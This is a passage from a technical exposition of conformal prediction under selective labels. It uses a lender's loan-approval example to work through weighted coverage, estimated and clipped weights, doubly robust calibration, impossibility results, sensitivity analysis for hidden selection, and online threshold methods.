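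When labels arrive at random, more are needed if some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. The simulation drew 345 × 91 labels, exactly enough if every class had received an equal share. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite. All the thresholds were finite in 90% of runs once enough labels were drawn to give the rarest class, on average, one and a half times the number it needed. The lender has the same problem, because only one applicant in 500 is an approved member of B.

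A few labels from the target population can also work less well than many from a different one. In the human-action data, the new population was people who were not in the old data. Han and colleagues compared coverage in the worst-covered tenth of the classes. Thresholds from the old data covered 79.3% there, while thresholds from 19 new labels per class covered 75.7% and produced larger sets. The new labels did better than the old data once there were about 42 per class. All these figures are somewhat pessimistic, because in a finite test set some classes rank among the worst partly by chance. Even thresholds from all the available new labels covered only 83.6%.

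### Loans with unequal weights

When approval probabilities differ, counting loans is no longer enough. The usual estimate of coverage is the weighted share of hits,

ĉ = Σ wᵢHᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Hᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Suppose that every loan has the same probability c of being a hit, independently of the others. Then wᵢHᵢ has variance wᵢ²c(1−c), and the variance of the estimate, given the weights, is

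c(1−c) · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

With n equally weighted loans, the variance of the coverage estimate would be c(1−c)/n. The weighted loans therefore give the same variance as n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² equally weighted loans, and n_eff is called the effective sample size.

| Loans | Number | Total weight | Sum of squared weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,500 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 4,500 |
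| Group B, everyone approved at 2% | 20 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
| Both groups together | 4,520 | 10,000 | 68,000 | 1,471 |
| Group B, half approved at 3% and half at 1% | 20 | 1,000 | 66,667 | 15 |
| Group B, approved according to payslips | 20 | 1,000 | 162,500 | 6 |

Adding B's loans to A's reduces the effective sample size from 4,500 to 1,471, because the combined estimate depends heavily on B's 20 loans. The figure of 1,471 applies only to overall coverage, and the effective sample size for B is still at most 20.

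Even for overall coverage, the effective sample size can be too optimistic, because hits may not be equally likely for everyone. A better approximation to the variance is

Σ wᵢ²(Hᵢ − ĉ)² / (Σ wᵢ)².

In the earlier case, true coverage is 91% in A and 50% in B, so overall coverage is 86.9%. The standard error calculated from the effective sample size of 1,471 is 0.9 percentage points. The better formula gives 1.4 points, and B's 20 loans account for 93% of the variance.

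The formula fails when there are no misses, because the estimated variance is then zero however few loans there are. The exact binomial calculations don't apply to unequal weights. Taufiq and colleagues noted in 2022 that the result on coverage for a single calibration sample had not yet been extended to shifted data. The rejection step in the later PAC method makes an exact check possible, because the loans it keeps need no weights. In the group approved at 3% and 1%, it keeps all five of the loans with weight 100 and about a third of the 15 with weight 33. That leaves about 10 loans for the check, fewer than the effective sample size of 15.

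Unequal approval rates also raise the minimum number of applicants that any method needs. Suppose that in the second world coverage is 70% for the half of B approved at 1% and still 90% for the other half. Coverage in B as a whole is again 80%, but only loans to the half approved at 1% help distinguish the two worlds. Telling them apart now takes at least 4,600 applicants instead of 3,600, even though the average approval rate is still 2%.

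### Clipped weights

Analysts often clip very large weights, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This reduces the variance but changes the population the estimate describes. As Duchi explains, weighted coverage is the coverage in a population where the weights determine how common each kind of case is.

Suppose the lender clips its weights at 10, again with coverage of 91% in A and 50% in B.

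| | Original weights | Weights clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of group A | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total weight of group B | 1,000 | 200 |
| Effective sample size | 1,471 | 4,232 |
| Estimated overall coverage | 86.9% | 90.1% |

The estimate is now 90.1%, which meets the 90% target, and the effective sample size has almost tripled. But this estimate is for a population in which B makes up 2% of applicants instead of 10%.

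Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, showed the same problem for estimates of average treatment effects. They simulated data with known treatment probabilities, some of them close to 0 or 1. The usual estimator had very wide confidence intervals. They then followed the common practice of trying several cut-offs and choosing the one that gave the shortest interval. As overlap got worse, these intervals moved away from the true effect and often missed it.

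They recommend treating the poorly overlapping cases separately. The analyst uses ordinary confidence intervals for the rest of the data. For the poorly overlapping cases, the analyst assumes a limit on how quickly outcomes can change with the features and computes the worst case under that limit. Relaxing the limit until the conclusion no longer holds shows how strong an assumption the conclusion requires. A lender that doesn't want to make such an assumption can keep the original weights and accept the wide interval, or state that its guarantee excludes the applicants it rarely approves.

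### Merged groups and repeated looks

Merging small groups can also provide enough loans, but it can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose B and four other groups each have 20 loans, with coverage of 60% in B and 98% in the others. Coverage in the merged group is 90.4%.

Han and colleagues found failures of this kind in real data. In one test, they set a single threshold using clip-art pictures of 65 kinds of objects and applied it to photographs. Average coverage was 98.1%, but coverage for the worst class was only 19.2%. Separate thresholds for each class, still set on the clip art, raised the worst class to 86.4% and roughly doubled the average set size. On some other datasets, separate thresholds barely helped, and which would happen could not be predicted from the old data.

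Looking only at the worst group leads to false alarms. If 20 groups each have 20 loans and true coverage of 90%, there is a 59% chance that at least one will show coverage of 75% or less. A low figure in one group is therefore a reason to collect more outcomes there, but not yet proof that the sets are failing.

Checking the same group repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose coverage in B is just below 90%, and the lender runs the 29-loan check on each new batch until the sets pass. Each batch has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so after 15 batches the lender is more likely than not to have a false certificate. If it plans 12 checks, it can divide the error allowance by 12 and require 53 hits in a row each time.

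A lender that wants to look after every new loan can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. Kaufmann and colleagues prove a bound from which the lender can build one. After t loans, the margin of error is proportional to

√( (x + η · log log(e·t)) / t ),

where x and η are constants that determine the confidence level. The double logarithm grows so slowly that the cost of unlimited looks is modest. For 95% confidence that coverage is not overestimated, one suitable choice of constants gives a margin of 6.6 points after 1,000 loans. A comparable bound for a single look planned in advance gives 3.9 points. Both margins are conservative at high coverage, because they allow for hits and misses being as unpredictable as coin tosses. With unequal weights, the lender can apply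 the same bound to the loans kept by the rejection step.

### Coverage without set size

Vacuous sets pass all of these checks because they always contain the outcome. A group's coverage therefore needs to be reported with the typical size of the group's sets and the share that are vacuous.

A mixture of vacuous and finite sets is harder to spot. Under the payslip rule, the 80% of group B without payslips get vacuous sets. Coverage in B is then 90% even if the sets miss the true outcome for half of the applicants with payslips, because 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping cases by the size of their sets, computing coverage for each size, and reporting the lowest value, which would reveal the problem here because it would be 50%.

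Higher confidence also makes prediction sets larger. Han and colleagues compared their high-confidence thresholds with ordinary conformal thresholds computed from the same labels in the human-action data. With 79 labels per class, just above the minimum of 74, the high-confidence sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones. With 149 labels, they were still more than twice as large. A group with only just enough outcomes for a guarantee will therefore probably have large sets, and making them smaller at the same confidence requires more outcomes.

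## When logging probabilities are unknown or selection has hidden causes

The lender in the running example runs a lottery, so it knows each applicant's chance of approval. Most lenders have to estimate that chance from their records, which makes the weights inaccurate. Their loan officers may also base decisions on things that nobody recorded, and then the weights are wrong even if the lender perfectly estimates the chance of approval given what is in its records.

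### Coverage lost to estimated weights

A lender without a lottery can fit a model that predicts approval from an applicant's features, then use one over the fitted probability as the weight. Fitting this model doesn't require repayment outcomes, so the lender can include rejected applicants in the training data, but it must exclude the calibration loans.

Taufiq and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage this costs. Scale the true weights w and the estimated weights ŵ so that each set averages 1 over the logged cases. Coverage under the target policy is then at least

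1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ − w|,

where E is the average over logged cases. The reason is that the estimated weights are correct for some other population, in which each kind of applicant is as common as those weights imply. Coverage there is at least 1 − α. Half the mean absolute error is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between that population and the real one, so coverage can't fall by more than that.

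A small average error in estimated approval probabilities can still do serious damage to coverage in a rare group. Suppose a lender approves applicants in group B with probability 8% if they have payslips and 0.5% if they don't, but its model omits payslips and estimates 2% for everyone in the group.

| | Loans | True weight | Estimated weight | True share of total weight | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
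| Group A | 4,500 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Group B, with payslips | 16 | 12.5 | 50 | 2% | 8% |
| Group B, without payslips | 4 | 200 | 50 | 8% | 2% |

The shares in two rows are each off by 6 points, so half the sum of the errors is 6 points and the marginal guarantee drops from 90% to 84%. If the lender calibrates inside B, the relevant shares are 20% and 80%, and the model reverses them, so the error is 60 points and the guarantee for B drops to 30%. Actual coverage in B was 68% when the lender ignored these weights, because the bound allows for worse cases. In general, an overall loss of Δ can mean a loss of up to Δ/p in a group that makes up a share p of applicants.

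Errors in estimated approval probabilities also affect the weights more when the probabilities are small. If the lender underestimates the probability by one percentage point, the weight rises from 2 to 2.04 in group A but doubles from 50 to 100 in group B. When the lender calibrates within B, an error that multiplies every weight in B by the same factor cancels, so only errors that differ between members of B matter.

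The lender can catch some of these errors without outcome data by checking whether its weighted loans resemble its applicants. Here, under the estimated weights, 80% of the loans in B went to people with payslips, but only 20% of the applicants in B have them. The check works only for recorded features.

How quickly the estimates improve depends on what the lender assumes about approval. Lee and colleagues note that if approval follows a simple formula with a few unknown coefficients, the largest error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. If the lender assumes only that approval varies smoothly, the rate depends on the number of features. With ten continuous features and a limit on how steeply the approval probability can change, halving the error takes roughly 4,000 times the data. Leaving features out is not a safe fix, because ignorability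 may depend on them. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for overlap, in which each added feature can make ignorability more believable but overlap harder to satisfy.

### Doubly robust coverage

A doubly robust method uses a model of approval and a model of outcomes, and its coverage approaches the target in large samples if either model is right. Lei and Candès's quantile-based intervals have this property. If the outcome model predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles correctly, the interval between them already contains the outcome for 90% of borrowers of every kind, so the calibration step leaves it almost unchanged, whatever the weights are.

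*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) builds double robustness into the calibration step. It gives two algorithms, one that splits the sample and another that uses all the data but requires further regularity conditions.

The usual construction goes as follows. Fix a threshold q, and let m(x) be the outcome model's estimate of the probability that an applicant with features x has a score of at most q. Let D be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 otherwise, let H be 1 if an approved applicant's score is at most q, and let π̂(x) be the estimated approval probability. Estimated coverage is the average, over all applicants, of

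m(x) + (D/π̂(x)) · (H − m(x)).

The first term is the outcome model's estimate. The second term corrects it with the model's weighted errors on approved loans. The lender then looks for the q at which the average equals 1 − α.

In the payslip example, take a threshold that covers everyone in B with payslips and 60% of those without, so that true coverage in B is 68%. Suppose the wrong approval model estimates 2% for everyone, and the wrong outcome model predicts 90% coverage for everyone. In expected numbers, the formula gives:

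| Approval model | Outcome model | Estimated coverage in B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 68% |
| Wrong | Right | 68% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 92% |

The bias is the average product of (π/π̂ − 1) and the error in m, where π is the true approval probability and π̂ is its estimate. Because the errors multiply, two models that are each off by 10% leave a bias of about 1%.

This protection still requires ignorability and overlap, and one of the two models must be correct within B, not just on average over all applicants. It fails if both models omit the same feature, as in the last row. It is also a large-sample result, so it guarantees little with 20 loans.

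### What no method can do without knowing the probabilities

Every guarantee for estimated weights so far depends on some model being accurate. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this dependence is unavoidable, because without prior knowledge of how the new population differs from the old one, a valid prediction set is infinitely long with high probability. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for the weaker guarantee that the sets contain at least 90% of the missing outcomes on average.

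Suppose features vary continuously and a method provides this guarantee for every population satisfying ignorability, without knowing the observation probabilities. Then, for any outcome y, the set for a randomly chosen missing case must contain y with probability at least 90% minus the probability that no outcome is missing. If outcomes can be any number, the sets have infinite expected length. If repayments are limited to a fixed range, the sets are about as uninformative as those for a group that the lender never approves.

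The proof, with the lender's numbers, goes like this:

1. Imagine a list of ten billion applicants drawn from the population, showing each one's features and whether the lender approved them. Picking 10,000 names without repeats gives the same distribution of data as sampling from the population. Allowing repeats changes the probability of any event by at most 10,000² divided by ten billion, or 1%.
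2. The list is a population in its own right. No two people on it have the same features, so the features determine approval, and every approval probability is 0 or 1. Ignorability holds.
3. Change the amount that each rejected person on the list would have repaid to y. The lender's records stay the same and the promise still applies, so the sets must contain y for at least 90% of rejected applicants.
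4. A longer list makes the 1% as small as we like. The method must therefore include y just as often in the original population.

The lender sees each combination of features only once, so it can't tell whether every applicant had a 2% chance of approval or 2% of applicants were certain to be approved and the rest had no chance.

The populations in this proof violate overlap. A known minimum probability would help, but requiring only that every probability be positive wouldn't, because the probabilities could still be arbitrarily small. If the lender knew only that everyone in B had at least a 2% chance of getting a loan, the weights would lie between 1 and 50, and the lender could build sets for the worst weights in that range. A finite 90% set would then take 450 loans in B, compared with nine under the lottery. The result also doesn't apply when features take only a few values, since the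 lender can then compare many applicants with identical features.

Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, study the difference between two actions' outcomes for the same person, such as how much more a borrower would repay on plan 1 than on plan 2. They assume ignorability and overlap, but with no known lower bound on the probability of each action. With at least one continuous feature, a prediction set that is valid for every such population must contain each possible difference with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite at any sample size. Their argument removes the assumptions one at a time.

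1. Start with any population that satisfies ignorability, even one where some people have no chance of getting plan 1. With a tiny probability ε, replace a person's plan with a coin flip. Overlap now holds, but a sample of fixed size almost never changes. A method that is valid under overlap must therefore be valid without it.
2. Cut the range of the continuous feature into so many cells that two borrowers in the sample almost never share one. Assigning a single plan to everyone in each cell satisfies ignorability, and a random mixture of such populations can reproduce the data from a population with hidden selection. The method must therefore be valid even when ignorability fails.
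3. Fill in each borrower's missing outcome so that the difference between the plans is exactly y. The records don't change, so the set must contain y at least 90% of the time.

Tao and colleagues also prove that the expected length is infinite when there are no features, but this result matters much less in practice. The proof relies on samples in which every borrower happened to get the same plan. With 20 borrowers and even odds, it guarantees only that the set contains a given difference in about one in a million samples. A method could therefore return short sets in nearly every sample and still have infinite expected length. The same is true of ordinary conformal sets for group B, which are infinite whenever the lottery approves fewer than nine people, about 0.2% of the time.

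Neither proof applies to the outcome of a single action when the lender knows the logging probabilities. Both proofs need populations in which those probabilities are 0 or 1, and a lender that ran a 2% lottery can rule those populations out. The lender also observes repayments on approved loans, so it can calibrate on them with the right weights.

When the probabilities are known, the lender can also build a prediction set for the difference between two plans. It builds a 95% set for each plan and takes every difference between an amount in one and an amount in the other, which gives at least 90% coverage. The result is usually too wide because the lender never sees both outcomes for one borrower. For example, if the two outcomes are independent standard normal variables, this interval runs from −3.92 to 3.92 and covers 99.4% of differences, while ±2.33 would cover 90%. Tao and colleagues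 show that a shortcut from Lei and Candès, which has no formal guarantee, covers only 75.5% in the same example.

In most of Tao and colleagues' simulations, the more cautious methods covered well even with estimated probabilities. They then divided the feature space into a fine checkerboard on which the treatment probability alternated between high and low. Standard learning software couldn't estimate this pattern accurately, and every method they tested, including the cautious ones, fell well short of its target coverage.

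### Selection for unrecorded reasons

Now suppose a loan officer chose whom to approve in B, partly on impressions from interviews. Of 1,000 applicants, the officer approved 20, and the sets contained 19 of the 20 repayments, or 95%. The records don't show how many of the other 980 the sets would have contained, so coverage in B could be anywhere from 19/1,000 (1.9%), if they would have missed all 980, to 999/1,000 (99.9%), if they would have contained them all. The width of this range always equals the share of applicants the officer rejected, so in group A, where that share is half, the range is 50 percentage points wide.

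To narrow the range, the lender has to assume something about the people it rejected. A common approach is to choose a sensitivity parameter, Γ (gamma), that limits how far hidden cases may differ from observed ones. Suppose the odds of a hit among rejected applicants are within a factor of Γ of the odds among approved applicants, so that Γ = 1 means no difference. If observed coverage is 90%, the odds of a hit are 9 to 1. With Γ = 2, the odds among rejected applicants are between 4.5 and 18, so their coverage is between 81.8% and 94.7%. Averaging in the 2% whom the officer approved gives 82.0% to 94.6% for the whole group.

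| Γ | Coverage in B (2% observed) | Coverage in A (50% observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 85.8% to 93.0% | 87.9% to 91.6% |
| 2 | 82.0% to 94.6% | 85.9% to 92.4% |
| 3 | 75.3% to 96.3% | 82.5% to 93.2% |
| No limit | 1.8% to 99.8% | 45% to 95% |

These ranges ignore sampling error in the observed coverage, which is large with only 20 loans. Even if all 20 are hits, we can certify 86% coverage among approved applicants but, with Γ = 2, only about 76% for the group.

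### Conformal sensitivity analysis

The same idea can produce prediction sets that remain valid under a limited amount of hidden selection. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022, *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*) and Jin, Ren and Candès (2021, *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*) independently developed equivalent algorithms for doing this.

Their Γ applies to decisions instead of hits. Write π(x) for the approval probability given the recorded features. They assume that also knowing what an applicant would repay would change the odds of approval by a factor of at most Γ in either direction. By Bayes' rule, this means that among people with the same features, each repayment amount is at most Γ times as common among approved applicants as among rejected ones, and vice versa. This allows a slightly wider range of coverage than limiting the odds of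 a hit by the same factor. With Γ = 2 and 90% observed coverage, coverage in B could be anywhere from 80.2% to 94.9%.

The correct weight for a loan is now one over the probability of approval given both the features and the repayment. The lender doesn't know that probability, but the assumption puts the weight between

1 + (1/Γ) · (1 − π)/π and 1 + Γ · (1 − π)/π.

For B, where π is 0.02, the ratio (1 − π)/π is 49. With Γ = 2 the weight lies between 25.5 and 99 instead of being exactly 50. The lender then finds the highest threshold that any weights in this range could produce:

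1. It sorts the loans by score, puts the new applicant at the top with an infinite score, and gives everyone their lowest possible weight.
2. Starting from the top, it switches one case at a time to its highest possible weight.
3. It stops when the switched cases hold at least α of the total weight. The threshold is the score of the last case it switched.

The resulting set contains the set that the true weights would give. If the lender knows π, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α at any sample size, for every population that satisfies the assumption. If the lender estimates π, coverage is also reduced by the loss described earlier for estimated weights, and the bound on that loss is now Γ times as large. To get a guarantee for B, the lender has to run the procedure inside B.

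As before, the set is vacuous if the new applicant alone holds more than α of the weight. In the worst case, however, the applicant now has the highest possible weight and every loan has the lowest. With 20 loans and Γ = 2, the applicant's share is 99/(99 + 20 × 25.5), or 16.3%. No finite set can guarantee a miss rate below that, so a 90% set contains every amount.

| Γ | Range of weights in B | Smallest miss rate a finite set can guarantee with 20 loans | Loans needed for a finite 90% set |
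|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 33.7 to 74.5 | 10.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 25.5 to 99 | 16.3% | 35 |
| 3 | 17.3 to 148 | 29.9% | 77 |

The number of loans grows roughly with the square of Γ. The lender's 20 loans are just enough for Γ = 1.5.

With many loans, the sets are finite but wider. For a 90% guarantee at Γ = 2, the threshold in B is around the 97.2nd percentile of the observed errors. In A, where half the outcomes are known, it is around the 94.7th.

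Part of this extra width is unnecessary because the algorithm allows combinations of weights that can't occur, such as 20 loans that together represent far fewer than 1,000 applicants. With many loans, requiring the weights to add up to the right total would lower B's threshold to about the 94.9th percentile. Yin and colleagues offer a version with such constraints, which make the weighted loans resemble the full population in chosen respects.

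Both versions were tested on simulated data with an 80% coverage target and a pattern of hidden selection chosen to be difficult. Sets that didn't account for hidden selection reached 80% coverage when there was none and fell further below it as selection became stronger. The sensitivity sets stayed at or above 80% throughout, and the constrained version had shorter intervals. The original intervals weren't much wider than necessary, since shrinking them by more than 10% to 15% brought coverage below the target.

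### Justifying a value of Γ

The lender can't estimate Γ from its records, because Γ describes people whose outcomes are missing. Yin and colleagues suggest using the recorded features as a guide. The lender removes one feature from its approval model, refits the model, and measures how much each applicant's odds of approval change. If removing income changes most applicants' odds by a factor of up to 1.5, then Γ = 1.5 allows for a hidden factor about as important as income.

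Payslips have a large effect by this measure. An applicant in B with payslips has an 8% chance of approval, against 2% for the group as a whole, so the odds differ by a factor of 4.3. A lender that had never recorded payslips might need a Γ that large, and its 20 loans could not then support a useful 90% guarantee. The comparison tends to overstate Γ, because a feature can strongly affect approval without being closely related to repayment. It can also understate Γ if the officers relied on something more important than any recorded feature.

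Yin and colleagues applied this approach to a US health survey of 1,107 participants to study whether eating a lot of fish raises blood mercury levels. They removed each of eight recorded features in turn and judged from the results that Γ between 1 and 3 was plausible. Assuming no hidden selection, most people's 80% intervals showed an increase. At Γ = 2, some but not all of these people's intervals still did.

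A lender can also report how much hidden selection its guarantee can withstand. If observed coverage in B is 95%, coverage in the whole group is at least 90% as long as the odds of a hit differ by a factor of at most about 2.1. Readers can then judge whether that is enough. This seems more useful than a guarantee at a single Γ, because nobody can verify the chosen value without observing some of the missing outcomes.

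### Loan officers who differ in leniency

If a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, its records can provide information about how rejected applicants would have repaid. Each officer sees the same mix of applicants, including in their unrecorded characteristics, so an applicant whom a strict officer rejected resembles others whom a lenient officer approved. Chen and colleagues treat the officer as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This approach fails if officers also set interest rates, because the officer could then affect repayment directly.

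Suppose two officers handle random halves of a group:

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants approved | 20% | 60% |
| Coverage among approved loans | 95% | 90% |
| Approved and covered, as a share of all applicants | 19% | 54% |
| Approved and missed, as a share of all applicants | 1% | 6% |
| Possible coverage in the group | 19% to 99% | 54% to 94% |

Both ranges describe the same population, so the group's coverage must lie where they overlap, between 54% and 94%. Chen and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are as tight as possible without further assumptions. Their proof is for classification labels, which include the yes-or-no label of whether a fixed set contains the outcome.

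The range is never wider than the share of applicants that the most lenient officer rejects. If that officer approves only 5% of group B, the range could be 95 points wide, and the method is of little use for that group. An additional assumption can narrow the range. If the lender is confident that its sets would cover at least half of the applicants of any hidden type, the lower limit in the two-officer example rises from 54% to 74%.

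A much stronger assumption gives a single number for coverage in the whole group. The lenient officer's approval rate is 40 percentage points higher than the strict one's, and the share of applicants who are both approved and covered is 35 points higher. Dividing 35 by 40 gives 87.5%. Chen and colleagues show that this ratio equals coverage in the whole group when, among people with the same recorded features, the officer's effect on approval is uncorrelated with the chance of being covered across hidden types. This holds, for example, if every officer responds to unrecorded characteristics in the same additive way. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications. In this example, it implies coverage of about 84% among the 40% of applicants whom even the lenient officer rejects, for whom the records contain no outcomes.

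Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with the single-number formula on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, using ten simulated loan officers whose decisions depended partly on an unrecorded variable. They hid the outcomes of the loans that the officers rejected and trained classifiers on the rest. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring selection. Classifiers trained with the bounds predicted better than those trained with the formula, even in simulations where the formula's stronger assumption held. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula did worse because it divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable. The experiment measured accuracy, not coverage, but a lender using the formula to estimate coverage would face the same instability whenever its officers approve applicants at similar rates.

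## Setting thresholds online when the prediction set decides what is revealed

The lender has so far set each threshold once, from a batch of past loans. It could instead issue a set for each case as it arrives, check whether the set contained the true outcome, and adjust the threshold before the next case. Some of these online methods guarantee coverage even if the population changes along the way, for example in a recession. But the lender's thresholds then affect which outcomes it sees. Under semi-bandit feedback, a narrow set hides the true outcome in exactly the cases that the model predicts worst.

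### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. Its simplest version adjusts the threshold directly. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1. For a lender whose largest loan is $10,000, the score could be the absolute error divided by $10,000. After round t, the new threshold is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η · (M_t − α),

where M_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it hit, and η is a step size that the lender chooses. With η = 0.05 and a 90% target, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045, or $450, and a hit lowers it by 0.005, or $50. Nine hits cancel one miss. The lender never needs the true outcome, only whether the set contained it.

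The coverage bound takes a few lines:

1. If the threshold falls below 0, the set is empty, so it misses and the threshold rises. If the threshold reaches 1, the set is vacuous, so it hits and the threshold falls. The threshold therefore always stays between −0.005 and 1.045.
2. Add up the updates over T rounds. Every intermediate threshold cancels (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves q_{T+1} − q_1 = η · (number of misses − αT).
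3. Dividing by ηT gives: miss rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/(ηT).
4. If the threshold starts at 0.1, it can end at most 0.945 higher. Since 0.945/0.05 = 18.9, the miss rate exceeds 10% by less than 19/T.

The argument uses no probability at all. It holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent picks to defeat the method.

To get a group guarantee, the lender keeps a separate threshold for each group and updates it only when a member of that group arrives. The same algebra then applies with the group's own number of rounds in place of T. Coverage in the group is at most 10 points below target after 190 of its rounds, and at most 1.9 points below after 1,000. After 20 rounds the bound is uninformative, because the shortfall it allows, 19/20, is larger than the 90% target itself.

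This guarantee applies to average coverage over past rounds. A group can have 100% coverage one year and 80% the next without violating it, and it doesn't limit the chance of a miss for the next applicant.

### Full and empty sets

A larger step gives a better bound. With η = 10, the miss rate exceeds 10% by less than 1/T, but most of the sets the lender would issue are vacuous. The threshold starts at 0.1, and a hit lowers it by 1, to −0.9. The next set is empty and misses, which raises the threshold to 8.1. Eight vacuous sets follow before the threshold returns to 0.1. If the set at 0.1 misses instead, nine vacuous sets follow. Either way, every ten rounds contain exactly nine hits and at least eight vacuous sets.

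*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a general trick for reaching 90% coverage with uninformative prediction sets. A forecaster issues the full set of outcomes in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10%. The trick also works inside every group, so a group coverage guarantee doesn't rule it out.

Their remedy is to require threshold-calibrated coverage, which means meeting the coverage target among the rounds that used each threshold. Full sets have 100% coverage and empty sets have 0%, so both fail a 90% target. Multivalid coverage extends the requirement to every combination of a group and a narrow range of thresholds. Bastani and colleagues achieve it with an error of order 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds in the combination. If group B has 1,000 rounds spread evenly over 40 threshold ranges, n is only 25 and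 1/√n is 20 percentage points.

### Overlapping groups

For overlapping groups, Ramalingam and colleagues set the threshold to a sum of group coefficients, as in the quantile regression for batch data. An applicant under 30 in group B gets the threshold θ_B + θ_young. After a miss, the lender raises both coefficients by η(1 − α), and after a hit it lowers both by ηα. This update also needs only the hit-or-miss bit. If the coefficients start at zero, telescoping the updates shows that a group's coverage error is at most the largest absolute value among the coefficients, divided by η times the number of rounds involving that group.

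The coefficients can drift apart while their sum stays reasonable. Ramalingam and colleagues prove only that they grow no faster than √T, where T is the total number of rounds across all groups. With a step size of 0.05 and 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them in B, the constants in their proof bound the error for B at about 60 percentage points. A separate threshold for B would lower that bound to 1.9 points. In their experiments the coefficients stayed very small, and they conjecture a much better bound for ordinary yes-or-no groups. Their method also reached the target faster than Bastani and colleagues' method.

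The multivalid method of Bastani and colleagues keeps a record of coverage for each group and threshold. This record concerns only the sets actually issued, so hit-or-miss feedback is enough to maintain it. However, their protocol reveals the true label after every round, and continuing to retrain the model on new cases requires those labels.

Some other methods guarantee low regret in every group. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the usual loss here is the pinball loss. Methods that only need the direction in which to move a threshold can use feedback on whether the prediction set contained the true label, but methods that compare the losses of many thresholds need the true label's score.

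Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a 50% coverage target, where half the cases have a score of 0.5 and half have a score of 1. A learner uses a threshold of 0.4 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Each threshold is only 0.1 below the score, so the learner has lower pinball loss than any fixed threshold, but its coverage is zero. A stronger condition, low regret on the rounds that used each threshold, does imply threshold-calibrated coverage if the scores are smoothly distributed.

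### A threshold that only moves down

Ge and colleagues give a different guarantee for semi-bandit feedback. If cases are independent draws from one population, then with high probability the set in *every* round has at least the target coverage.

1. Start with an infinite threshold, so that the set is vacuous and the true outcome is always visible.
2. After each round, record the score of the true outcome. If the set missed, record the current threshold instead.
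3. For each possible threshold, compute the share of recorded scores above it. Add a safety margin of √(ln T / t), where T is the planned number of rounds and t is the number so far.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the share plus the margin is at most α, but never raise the threshold.

The substitution in step 2 is harmless because step 4 never raises the threshold. After a miss, the forecaster knows only that the score was above the current threshold, so the case would also be a miss at any threshold it considers later. If thresholds could rise, the forecaster would need to know how far above the threshold the score was.

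The margin comes from a standard inequality that bounds the gap between the observed and true distributions at all thresholds simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never drops below the ideal one that unlimited data would give. Regret against the ideal threshold is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the miss rate, so it does not apply when the loss is set size.

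Ge and colleagues tested the method over 10,000 rounds with a 90% target on three tasks: classifying images into 1,000 classes, finding the right document among 51, and setting auction reserve prices so that the item sells 90% of the time. The method's threshold never fell below the ideal one. Adaptive conformal inference fell short of 90% on all three tasks.

That failure applies to the original version of adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a coverage level and converts it into a threshold using the quantiles of past scores. Under semi-bandit feedback, the forecaster has those scores only for cases where its set contained the true outcome. If its sets have covered 90% of cases, the 90th percentile of the recorded scores is only the 81st percentile of all scores. The sets become too narrow, more true outcomes stay hidden, and the quantiles become more biased. A version that adjusts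 the threshold directly, with steps that shrink over time, reached the target in the same experiments. It was slow, because a step size that suits probabilities may be far too small for auction bids.

### Thresholds as arms of a bandit

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed population. They treat the problem as a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K "arms" and sees the result. Each arm is a candidate threshold.

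1. The learner gives every threshold a weight and draws one with probability proportional to its weight. Occasionally it draws uniformly at random instead.
2. After a hit, it sees the true outcome and computes the loss of every threshold. After a miss, it knows that narrower sets would also have missed, and it fills in an optimistic stand-in for the wider ones.
3. It raises the weights of the thresholds that did well.

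The loss has two terms, one for a hit or miss and a very small one related to set size. At a 90% target, a hit adds 0.19 to the loss and a miss adds 0.91. The size term shrinks towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

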